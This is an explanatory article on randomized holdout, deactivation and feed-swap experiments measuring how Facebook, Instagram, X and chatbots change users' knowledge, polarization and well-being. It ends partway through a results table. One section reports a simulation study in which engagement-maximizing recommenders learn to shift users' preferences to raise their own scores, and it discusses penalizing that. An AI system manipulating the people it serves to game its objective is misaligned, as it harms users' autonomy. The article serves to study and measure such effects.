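# Holdout and deactivation experiments as baselines for how AI systems change people

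## What does a holdout or deactivation experiment measure?

Holdout and deactivation experiments are randomized trials that measure how a digital system changes the people who use it. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that goes without a system, or one feature of it, while others receive it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a set time, typically a few weeks. Economists and political scientists have run such trials on social media, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Both designs estimate a baseline, which is the state a person would have been in without the system or feature. The effect is the difference between that state and the person's actual state.

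Suppose a user, Ana, starts talking with an AI assistant most days in January, when she rates her support for a carbon tax at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. In December she rates it at 60. During the same year, fuel prices changed, an election campaign filled the news, and two of her friends began supporting the tax. How many of the 20 points did the assistant cause?

The easy answer, "all twenty," uses Ana's January rating as the baseline for her December rating. This works only if her opinion would have stayed the same all year without the assistant, and nothing she did that year can test that. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with someone who takes an aspirin for a headache, which then goes away. The person before taking the aspirin and the person after are two separate experimental units, and each has one missing outcome. Nobody saw what the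 aspirin would have done earlier, or whether the headache would have gone away by itself later.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(1) for Ana's December rating if she uses the assistant and Y(0) for her rating if she does not. Her individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). We can observe only one of these ratings, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. He also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. So "the effect of the assistant on Ana" has no definite size until someone specifies what she would have done instead.

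The problem hardly matters for a light switch, because we can flick it off and on and feel sure that we know both outcomes for the same room. As Holland spelled out, this confidence assumes that the room's response does not change over time and that the earlier flick does not affect the later response. Neither assumption holds for people, because their views drift and persuasion can leave carry-over, an effect of earlier exposure that remains after the exposure ends. The alternative is to estimate the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across a group, instead of the effect on a single person, by giving the system to some people and withholding it from others.

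As an example, the table shows four people's December ratings under both conditions. A real experiment could observe each person's rating under only one of them.

| Person | Y(1), with the assistant | Y(0), without it | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Chloe | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Dev | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Mean | 50 | 45 | +5 |

Half of Ana's twenty-point change would have happened without the assistant, but a researcher cannot observe that. She can instead draw two of the four names at random, give those two people the assistant, and compare the two groups' mean ratings in December. If she draws Ana and Ben, she observes ratings of 60 and 40 for them and 50 and 40 for Chloe and Dev, so the difference in means is 5. The six possible pairs are equally likely and produce differences of 5, 25, 0, 10, −15 and 5. The mean of these is 5, the true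 average effect. The statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed this estimator in 1923, and *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) restates his result that it is unbiased, meaning right on average over all possible draws. A single draw from four people can be far from the true effect, so real trials enrol hundreds or thousands.

A larger sample doesn't help if people choose for themselves whether to use the assistant. Suppose Ana and Chloe, the two people it affects most, are also the two who like it and sign up. The comparison then gives 25, five times the true effect, and a million users who sorted themselves similarly would give much the same answer. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates this problem with 500 patients and a treatment that harms them by about half a point on average. If a doctor knows how the treatment would affect each patient and treats only those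 it won't make worse off, the treated patients come out 2.17 points ahead of the rest. If the doctor flips a coin to decide whom to treat, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect.

The average effect in the table is 5, but none of the four people has an effect of 5. Holland warned that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person.

### Assignment, compliance and dropout

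Participants do not always follow their random assignment. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is a good example for learning the vocabulary. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to one of the two feeds the platform then offered, an algorithmic one and a chronological one that showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. They paid participants a few dollars to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

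Their main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they kept to it. This keeps the comparison random, whereas excluding people who didn't comply would reintroduce self-selection, because they differ from those who did. Compliance, the share who did as assigned, was 85% by participants' own reports and 89% among the smaller number whose setting a browser extension recorded. When compliance is partial, the intention-to-treat effect usually understates the treatment's effect on those who take it. If 80% of the people paid to leave a platform do so, and nobody in the control group leaves, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.08 implies an effect of 0.10 on those who left because of the payment, provided that the payment affects the outcome only by getting people to leave.

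Attrition, or dropout before the final measurement, biases the comparison when the two groups lose different kinds of people. In the X trial, participants assigned to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those assigned to keep theirs (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues checked their results with Lee bounds, which trim the group with more finishers, first from the top of the outcome scale and then from the bottom, to show how far uneven dropout could have shifted the estimate. They concluded that uneven dropout did not explain their findings.

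Studies mostly report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. This makes it possible to compare effects on a seven-point opinion scale with effects on a happiness index. If ratings like Ana's have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.12 SD is 3 points. Effects of this order of magnitude are normal in the field. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools a deactivation trial from the 2022 French presidential election with earlier trials and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 SD.

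### What the comparison group does instead

Two trials of the same platform can measure quite different quantities, because each measures an effect relative to a particular alternative. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. The estimate therefore compares Facebook with the activities that replace it, which may be very different for a lonely user and a sociable one. The estimate also depends on what the control group does. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report a six-week trial before the 2020 election in which the controls also deactivated for the first week. The gain of 0.060 SD in emotional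 state among those who left Facebook is therefore the effect of six weeks away compared with one week away.

A feed-algorithm swap keeps everybody on the platform and randomly changes how the posts they see are chosen and ordered, so any effect the platform has under both feeds cancels out of the comparison. The X trial is of this kind. So, more or less, is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), which cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Such a trial can measure how attitudes respond to a different mix of posts, but not whether Facebook as a whole polarizes people.

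In trials of persuasive chatbots, the treatment may be a single conversation, and the untreated arm gets no persuasive contact. In some designs, untreated participants only answer the attitude questions. The difference between the arms then includes the effects of everything that comes with chatting, such as the attention, the time spent and any guess about what the researchers hope to find. Other designs remove those effects by giving the untreated arm a conversation on an unrelated subject. An earlier Facebook trial used a similar control. The 2014 trial, listed in the appendix to Allcott and colleagues' 2020 study, had 84 college women spend twenty minutes either browsing Facebook or researching ocelots.

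A stricter comparison gives the control group other material on the same subject, such as an article with the same facts. The difference between the groups then measures what the conversation adds beyond the information. If a chatbot moves people by 8 points compared with no material, and the article moves them by 6, the effect under this design is 2 points. Both the 8 and the 2 are correct, but a headline that quotes either is nearly useless unless it names the comparison.

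### Three baselines for the same person

These arms involve three baselines that are easy to confuse. Ana uses the assistant all year and ends at 60. In this example, she would have ended at 50 if she had never used it, at 58 if she had stopped at the end of November, because most of its effect would have lasted, and at 57 if she had used a rival assistant all year. The assistant's effect on her is therefore 10 points against the never-exposed baseline, 2 against the withdrawn baseline and 3 against the alternative.

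Deactivation experiments compare people who keep using a platform with people who have stopped using it (the withdrawn baseline). They recruit existing users, often people who have used the platform for years, and measure how much of its influence fades within a few weeks of leaving. A holdout drawn from existing users does the same. If some of the influence persists, the result is smaller than the full effect of exposure. An experiment could therefore find no change after people leave even if the platform had a large effect on them that became permanent long ago.

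The X trial shows that the result can depend on whether an experiment turns the algorithm on or off. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of their political attitudes by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one moved the same index by 0.02 SD, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts after it was turned off. A researcher who had only the data on turning the algorithm off might well have concluded that it was harmless.

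Estimating effects against the never-exposed baseline requires randomizing before exposure begins, for instance by holding back a new product from some people at launch. This is hard to do once most people already use a system. The half of the X trial that switched the algorithmic feed on only approximates this baseline. The algorithmic feed was the default, and the 24% of participants on the chronological feed had opted out of it, so some had probably used the algorithmic feed before. They may also have differed from the other participants in their traits. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for measured traits such as age and education, but they concede that unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control, could account for part of the asymmetry.

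Members of even a perfect holdout at launch have friends who use the system, so the holdout does not show what the world would be like without it. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a trial in which a get-out-the-vote message went to 61 million Facebook users in 2010. About 60,000 recipients voted because of the message itself, and another 280,000 people voted because of its influence through close friends. Comparing recipients with non-recipients misses most of an effect like that, since part of it appears in the comparison group.

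Experiments that swap one feed algorithm for another estimate effects against the alternative baseline, as do chatbot trials that give the comparison group an article on the same subject. Long-standing users are still affected by the old feed after a swap, so the alternative being tested is the new feed after years of the old one.

### Why anyone wants a baseline for each user

Group averages may be enough for a regulator or a platform, but the way developers train these systems creates a need for finer measurements. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders, programs that pick which items to show a user, and in particular those that learn to maximize engagement over a long horizon. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a long-horizon recommender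 can raise its score by moving the user towards one of those tastes. The score doesn't prevent this, because it measures how well the items suit the user's tastes at the time, however the user came by them.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When they scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the short-sighted recommender dropped to 1.99 and the long-run one to −0.08, or roughly no value. The users were artificial, and the setting was built so that changing them would raise the recommender's score. The result shows that an incentive to change users can exist, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

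Carroll and colleagues proposed penalizing a recommender for departures from the user's natural preference shift, their term for how the user's preferences would move without the recommender's interference. They approximated this shift with a recommender that picks items at random. Their rule would penalize Ana's assistant for only the ten points it caused. Measuring from her starting point would penalize it for all twenty, including the ten it did not cause, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to hold her at 40 while the world around her changed. However, the natural-shift rule requires Ana's own Y(0), the 50 in the table, which nobody can observe in real life.

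## What changes when people are paid to leave a platform?

The largest deactivation experiments concern Facebook, and they took place in the weeks before elections.

### From the advertisement to the final survey

Allcott and colleagues ran a trial before the 2018 US midterm election, and later researchers reused much of its design. They recruited through Facebook ads for a study about "internet browsing". The ads did not mention leaving Facebook, a detail that could have attracted people who already wanted to leave. About 1.9 million users saw the ads and 32,201 clicked. The researchers kept those who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, asked for their consent, surveyed them on their politics, news habits and mood, and discarded careless or invalid responses, which left 2,897 people.

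Each participant then stated the smallest payment for which they would stay off Facebook for four weeks. In ordinary bargaining, people ask for more than they would accept, so the researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which removes the incentive to do so. A computer had already generated an offer, which the participant could not see. If the offer was higher than the stated price, the participant received the full offer for leaving. If it was lower, there was no deal. Suppose a woman would leave for $60 but asks for $120. If the offer is $150, she receives $150, the same as if she had asked for $60. If the offer is $102, she misses a deal she wanted. If she instead asks for $30 and the offer is $40, she has to leave for less than she wanted.

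The computer randomly offered $102 to about a third of participants and nothing to almost everyone else. (A handful were offered a random amount up to $170.) The researchers restricted the comparison to the 1,661 people who had asked for less than $102. Of these, the 580 offered $102 formed the treatment group, and the 1,081 offered nothing formed the control group. Since everyone had named a price before learning the offer, the researchers could remove people from the control group who would have refused the money. Otherwise, only the control group would have included the users most attached to Facebook.

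A program checked that accounts stayed closed by loading each participant's public profile page, which exists only while the account is active. It checked people who were supposed to be away about four times a day and emailed anyone who had come back. The treatment group's accounts were closed on 90% of these checks, compared with 2% for the controls. Two days after the election, the researchers sent a final survey that repeated most of the original questions. Only 24 of the 1,661 people failed to complete it, so dropout can hardly have affected the results.

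### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

People who left Facebook knew slightly less about the news. They spent 15% less time on news and scored 0.14 points lower on a quiz about recent events, on which the control group averaged 7.26 out of 10. An index that combined the quiz with attention to the news fell by 0.19 SD. Leaving had no detectable effect on whether people recognized false stories as false.

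Leaving also lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD. The largest component of the index was how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view, compared with the other party's. This measures what people saw rather than what they thought, so it isn't surprising that it changes when people stop looking at Facebook. When Allcott and colleagues removed this component, the estimate shrank and was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

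The better evidence that attitudes changed comes from nine questions on political issues, such as free trade and racial bias in policing. The average Democrat and the average Republican differed by 1.47 SD in the control group and by 1.35 SD among those who left, about 8% less. Affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own, was also lower among those who left, but chance could explain the difference.

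Well-being rose by 0.09 SD among people paid to leave Facebook. They reported more satisfaction with their lives and less anxiety and depression, although their answers to daily text messages about their mood did not change significantly. Before the trial, participants who used Facebook more were less happy, and this correlation implied an effect of about 0.23 SD for the same amount of use, more than double what the randomized experiment found. The correlation may be larger because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

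By far the largest effect was on how much people wanted to use Facebook. Several weeks after the trial ended, those who had left reported using the mobile app for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 23%. The price they asked for another four weeks away also fell, by up to 14%. These changes in taste outlasted the treatment, but the evidence on use has a weakness, because among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's own records, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant.

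### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

Two years later, researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with help from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta placed invitations in users' feeds, closed the accounts and supplied records of how much people used the platforms. It also paid for the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

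The researchers randomly assigned 27% of participants to receive $150 for staying off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The other 73%, the control group, received $25 for staying off for only the first week. Because the control group also left, both groups went through the same procedure and knew the study was about leaving. This reduced the risk that one group would drop out more than the other or give answers it thought the researchers wanted.

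Because the controls also left for a week, they don't show what happens to people who never leave. Suppose that one week away permanently changes an attitude by 0.05 SD, and that five more weeks add 0.03. Leaving for six weeks then changes the attitude by 0.08 SD, but the controls have also moved by 0.05, so the trial yields an estimate of 0.03. If the effect of the first week instead vanishes once people return, the trial yields the full 0.08. Meta's records show that the controls went back to using the platforms almost as much as before, so the two groups' platform use did differ greatly that autumn, but usage records don't reveal whether the controls' attitudes went back as well.

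On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the people who were supposed to stay off the platform still used it. The researchers adjusted for this, so their estimates are for the effect of not using the platform at all.

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.090 SD. Most of the drop came from people posting about politics and signing petitions online less often, which is close to true by definition, since people who are off Facebook have one fewer place to do these things. Leaving either platform had no detectable effect on turnout, and the estimates rule out changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

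Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of political knowledge, but it did affect two parts of the index differently. People who left scored 0.098 SD lower on telling real news events from invented ones, and 0.042 SD higher on telling true statements from misinformation then in circulation. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. The improvement did not remain significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, so it is weaker evidence than the loss of news knowledge. Both changes make sense if Facebook carries a lot of news and some of it is false.

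Polarization hardly changed. The estimates rule out an effect on issue opinions larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, whereas the 2018 trial found a reduction of 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a presidential campaign exposes people to politics whether or not they use Facebook, or because of the choice of issues. The 2018 estimate also came from a much smaller sample, so part of it may have been due to chance.

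The most contentious estimate concerns votes for Donald Trump. The researchers scored each participant as 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, which is the change that would result if 1.3% of Trump voters switched to Biden or 2.6% stayed at home. If leaving had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). But the researchers tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, so one or two could look striking by chance. They had therefore committed in advance to using an adjusted figure, Q, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. The Trump estimate had a Q of 0.076, above their threshold of 0.05.

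Two findings are reasons to take the estimate seriously anyway. About 20% of the controls reported a different vote from the one they had planned at the start, so people could still change their minds. The 2018 trial had also found a shift away from Republican candidates that narrowly missed significance. But opinions of Trump barely changed. From that small change and how closely such opinions track votes, Allcott and colleagues calculate an expected fall of about 0.008, less than a third of what they found. The estimate is best treated as a lead for another trial to follow up.

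### Mood, and where the time went

Participants in the same experiment reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. In the companion paper on emotional state, Allcott and co-authors report that leaving Instagram improved people's emotional state by 0.041 SD and leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060 SD. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple outcomes. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the gain is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average.

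The Instagram gain was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD, and the Facebook gain was larger among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and a search through many subgroups will usually turn up a few that stand out by chance.

In the 2018 trial, people who had left Facebook said they spent less time on other social media and more time offline. In 2020, some participants let the researchers track their phone use, and the records showed a different pattern. Leaving Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. Habits may have changed in two years, but phone records are also better evidence than recollection. So the gains in mood probably owe more to differences between apps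 than to time spent with friends, particularly for Instagram.

Phone records did not cover everything people did instead of using the platform, and what they did instead matters a great deal when the outcome is an attitude towards other people.

### When leaving made attitudes worse

For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues had users in Bosnia and Herzegovina stay off Facebook for a week in July 2019. They chose the week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Ethnic identity is unusually prominent at that time of year. Users who left Facebook reported a lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

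A plausible explanation is that people who left Facebook talked more with those who lived near them. *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the effect was more prevalent among people in ethnically homogeneous areas. Someone in such an area who stops using Facebook may spend the week of the commemoration talking only with members of their own group about what other groups did to them, and miss the expressions of regret from those groups that they might have seen online. The researchers could not randomize where people lived, so the difference between areas may have some other cause.

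The effect of Facebook can depend heavily on what people's lives are like without it. Suppose two people both rate another ethnic group at 50 out of 100 while they use Facebook. Without it, the one in a mixed town would rate the group at 51, and the one in a homogeneous village would rate it at 44. Facebook therefore lowers the first person's rating by 1 point and raises the second person's by 6, even if both see the same posts. A trial that recruits mostly from such towns would show slight harm, while one that recruits mostly from such villages would show a benefit, and both results would be correct for their own participants.

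The Bosnian trial shows that researchers cannot assume the life people return to when they leave Facebook is neutral. But the trial was small, with 556 people, and covered one exceptional week, so it does not establish that Facebook generally improves relations between ethnic groups.

### Do the trials agree?

A trial during the 2022 French presidential election helps connect the American and Bosnian results. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* covers 2,246 regular users who were willing to leave for €80. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to leave and found no overall effect on attitudes to social or political groups. Fewer than 40% of those assigned to leave said they hadn't checked their feed at all, so the intention-to-treat estimates probably understate the effects of staying off Facebook. The researchers also sent advice on finding reliable news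 to some of those who left, but it did little to make up for the news they missed.

CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* page summarizes a trial published in 2025, in which researchers cut off multimedia on WhatsApp, rather than the whole service, to reduce Brazilians' exposure to likely sources of misinformation before the 2022 election. Participants recalled fewer of the false rumours in circulation, but their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate.

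| Trial | What people gave up | Knowledge | Polarization | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | Facebook, 4 weeks | Less news knowledge | Lower | Higher |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | Facebook, 1 week | Less news knowledge | Lower regard for other ethnic groups | Higher |
| US, 2020 | Facebook, 6 weeks against 1 | Less news knowledge | No significant change | Higher |
| US, 2020 | Instagram, 6 weeks against 1 | No significant change overall | No significant change | Higher, but misses the adjusted threshold |
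| France, 2022 | Facebook, about 3 weeks | Less news knowledge | No significant change | Higher |
| Brazil, 2022 | WhatsApp multimedia, the weeks before the election | Fewer false rumours recalled | No significant change | No significant change |

In all four Facebook trials, people who left knew less about the news and felt a little better. The results for polarization ranged from a reduction to an increase, and the largest trial found almost no effect.

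Experiments outside this group agree less about well-being. Allcott and co-authors compared their estimates with seven earlier trials that kept people off social media for at least a week. The precision-weighted average gain was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the Facebook gain in 2020. Individual estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140, which suggests that small samples account for much of the disagreement. ScienceBlog, a news site, describes a wider set of 40 experiments in which people gave up social media or cut back. The average effect was between small and indistinguishable from zero, and in eight of the experiments people felt worse. As the site points out, participants knew which group they were in and had often heard that social media was bad for them, which should have made a benefit easier to find.

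Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, a working paper from December 2025, describes a planned trial that could show how well the results hold elsewhere. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the trial would ask more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks. It would measure news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, and compare countries by income, inequality and democracy.

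### Does a small effect of leaving mean a small effect of the platform?

The 2020 results do not support the broad conclusion that Facebook did little to American politics, partly because of who took part in the trial. People who accept money to leave differ from people who refuse it. In 2018, after weighting their sample to resemble Facebook's users, Allcott and colleagues found that people wanted a median of $100 and a mean of $180 to stay away for four weeks. Their trial didn't measure the effects of leaving on the large minority of participants who wanted more than it offered. In 2020, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the study. Researchers can weight a sample to match the population only on traits they have measured, such as age or party.

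It is unclear in which direction this biases the results. Someone who would refuse $500 might be a lonely person who relies on Facebook as her main source of company and would feel much worse without it, or a compulsive user who would benefit most from leaving. There are only mixed hints from comparing heavier and lighter users. Effects did not differ consistently between the two groups in the 2018 trial, but in the 2020 trial, leaving Facebook had larger effects on participation and on trust in the election among heavy users.

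The trials' short length is a bigger problem, because they use the withdrawn baseline and so capture only influence that fades within weeks. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. If Facebook were responsible for all of the recent growth, and leaving reversed it at the same speed, five weeks away would lower polarization by roughly 0.002 SD. The 2020 estimate for Facebook had a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to about zero, so even the largest deactivation trial to date could not have detected a change that small. The trial could have detected a large effect that fades soon after people leave, so it is good evidence against an effect of that kind.

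The 2018 trial gives some reason to think that the length of time off the platform matters less for mood. Participants' answers to text-message surveys showed no sign that the benefit grew from week to week, and if anything the estimates were largest in the first week. But the lack of a trend over four weeks is weak evidence about effects over several years.

Participants in these trials also leave while their friends stay. Felton (2026) argues that critics of social media are concerned with a different intervention, its mass adoption by American teenagers, which changed social life for users and non-users alike. A girl who quits Instagram while her classmates stay on it may miss party invitations. If the whole class quit, the invitations would reach her some other way. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to show up in whole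 populations. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes their view of the problem as a "collective action trap", in which any teenager who leaves first loses out. If they are right, trials that pay individuals to leave could show little or no benefit, even where everyone would gain from leaving together.

One study comes closer to measuring the effect of mass adoption. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so economists could compare students at colleges that had it with those at colleges that did not yet. As Allcott and co-authors recount, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD. That figure includes the effect of one's friends joining, yet it is only about 40% larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020. However, the two estimates come from different decades and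 different kinds of user. The Facebook of 2004 also had no news feed, so we can learn little from it about today's recommendation algorithms.

Finally, leaving a platform removes many things at once. People who deactivated their Facebook accounts lost both the ranking algorithm and the posts themselves, including news, family birthdays and group discussions, though they could still write to friends privately on Messenger. Some of these losses may push a person's attitudes in opposite directions. Something similar probably happened with knowledge in the 2020 results, where people lost real news and false stories together and their overall score hardly changed. An algorithm could likewise have a sizeable effect that is cancelled out by the effect of friends' posts, and a deactivation trial would show no effect.

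Carroll and colleagues propose penalizing a recommender for the changes it causes in a user. Calculating that penalty would require knowing how much of the effect comes from the algorithm, but comparing people who have Facebook with people who don't cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of having friends there.

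## What changes when only the feed algorithm is swapped?

Feed-algorithm swaps can separate the two, because participants keep their accounts and their friends while researchers change only the ranking.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known swap came from the same project as the 2020 deactivation trial. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, covering the end of the presidential campaign, the vote and the dispute over the result.

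Some critics of social media had proposed chronological feeds as a remedy for political division. One hypothesis was that such a feed would reduce polarization on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics chose the research questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons.

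People switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active while there. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Two other experiments in the project, one on like-minded sources and one on reshared posts, had similar results.

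The swap changed how much people saw as well as what they saw, which is one reason to interpret the results cautiously. Suppose a woman sees 100 posts a day on the algorithmic feed, 5 of them from untrustworthy sources. On the chronological feed the untrustworthy share rises to 8.5%, but she gets bored and sees only 60 posts, so she still sees about 5 untrustworthy ones. If her opinions don't change, we have learned little about whether misinformation affects them, because her exposure to it barely changed.

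A chronological feed is also an odd baseline for an algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that Facebook's stock of available posts makes sense only if something ranks it. Without ranking, a user would get posts from every group she had joined and comments by every friend, and people who post constantly would crowd out everyone else. Few people would choose such a feed, so a comparison with it is weak evidence about better-designed alternatives.

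The participants' friends mostly stayed on algorithmic feeds, so the experiment, like the deactivation trials, cannot show what would happen if everyone changed at once, for instance if a law required chronological feeds.

### Which algorithm was the control group using?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the control group's algorithmic feed during this experiment. These emergency changes were designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported them, so readers might assume that the control group kept the ordinary Facebook algorithm.

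The omission matters because they had found that the fraction of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. A reader could take this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count users' views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views dropped by about 24% during the period from election day to March 2021.

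A rough calculation of how much the emergency changes could explain assumes that untrustworthy posts made up 10% of the chronological feed, and so an average of 5.9% of the algorithmic feed over the three months. It also assumes that the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% from election day onwards, which was a little over half of the study. Without the changes, that share would have been about 6.8%, so the algorithmic feed would still have had a smaller share of untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but by 32% instead of 41%.

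This calculation assumes the 24% is accurate, which is generous. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content by ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues defined it by users' records of spreading misinformation. Election misinformation may also have surged after the vote, in which case the emergency changes did more than the drop suggests. The public does not know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each did.

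Part of the defence is that Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, an editor at *Science*, which published the paper, saw no need to correct it but worried about people citing it before the 2024 election. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it did during the study. Meta and its research partners both said the company had no control over the conclusions.

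That reply deals with interference, but the more basic problem is that the comparison group's treatment changed partway through. Researchers preregister their experiments by publicly committing to a design before they start, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the paper's other results might not replicate if the experiment were rerun under the ordinary algorithm, but they offer no evidence that the results on attitudes would have been different. Their criticism does much more to weaken the claim that the algorithm reduces misinformation than to weaken the finding that three months on a chronological feed did not change people's politics.

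### Two experiments in one on X

A larger difficulty with the Meta result is that the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so Guess and colleagues could test switching the algorithm off but not switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues could test both because X offered both feeds. They recruited participants through the polling firm YouGov, without help from X, and asked each person which feed they used before randomly assigning them to one.

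Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people randomly assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay. Differences between the two starting groups can't be attributed to random assignment, because people had chosen their own starting feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right on all three subjects in the survey. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched gave higher priority to conservative policy concerns such as immigration and crime (by 0.11 SD). They were also more inclined to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable (0.08 SD), and their views on the war in Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's (0.12 SD). An index combining all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 SD (95% CI 0.04 to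 0.21, p = 0.004). Because the index pools these questions, its result is less likely to be a chance finding from running many tests.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. This half of the experiment had three times as many people as the half that switched it on, so a small sample cannot explain the result. The combined index moved by 0.017 SD (p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12, far outside that range. Even if the true effect of switching on were only 0.04, the bottom of its confidence interval, a full reversal would be −0.04, just outside that range.

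Neither switch affected party loyalties or feelings about the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues combined these in one index, which changed by less than 0.01 SD in both halves of the experiment. They suggest that party feeling is too stable to change in a few weeks, while views about a current event change more easily. Someone who sees hostile posts about Ukraine's president for a month might come to doubt him without liking Democrats any less.

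The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views barely changed. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the average shift of 0.12 SD combines a larger effect on some people with almost none on others.

The raw results for all four groups are striking when placed side by side.

| Outcome at the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
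|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
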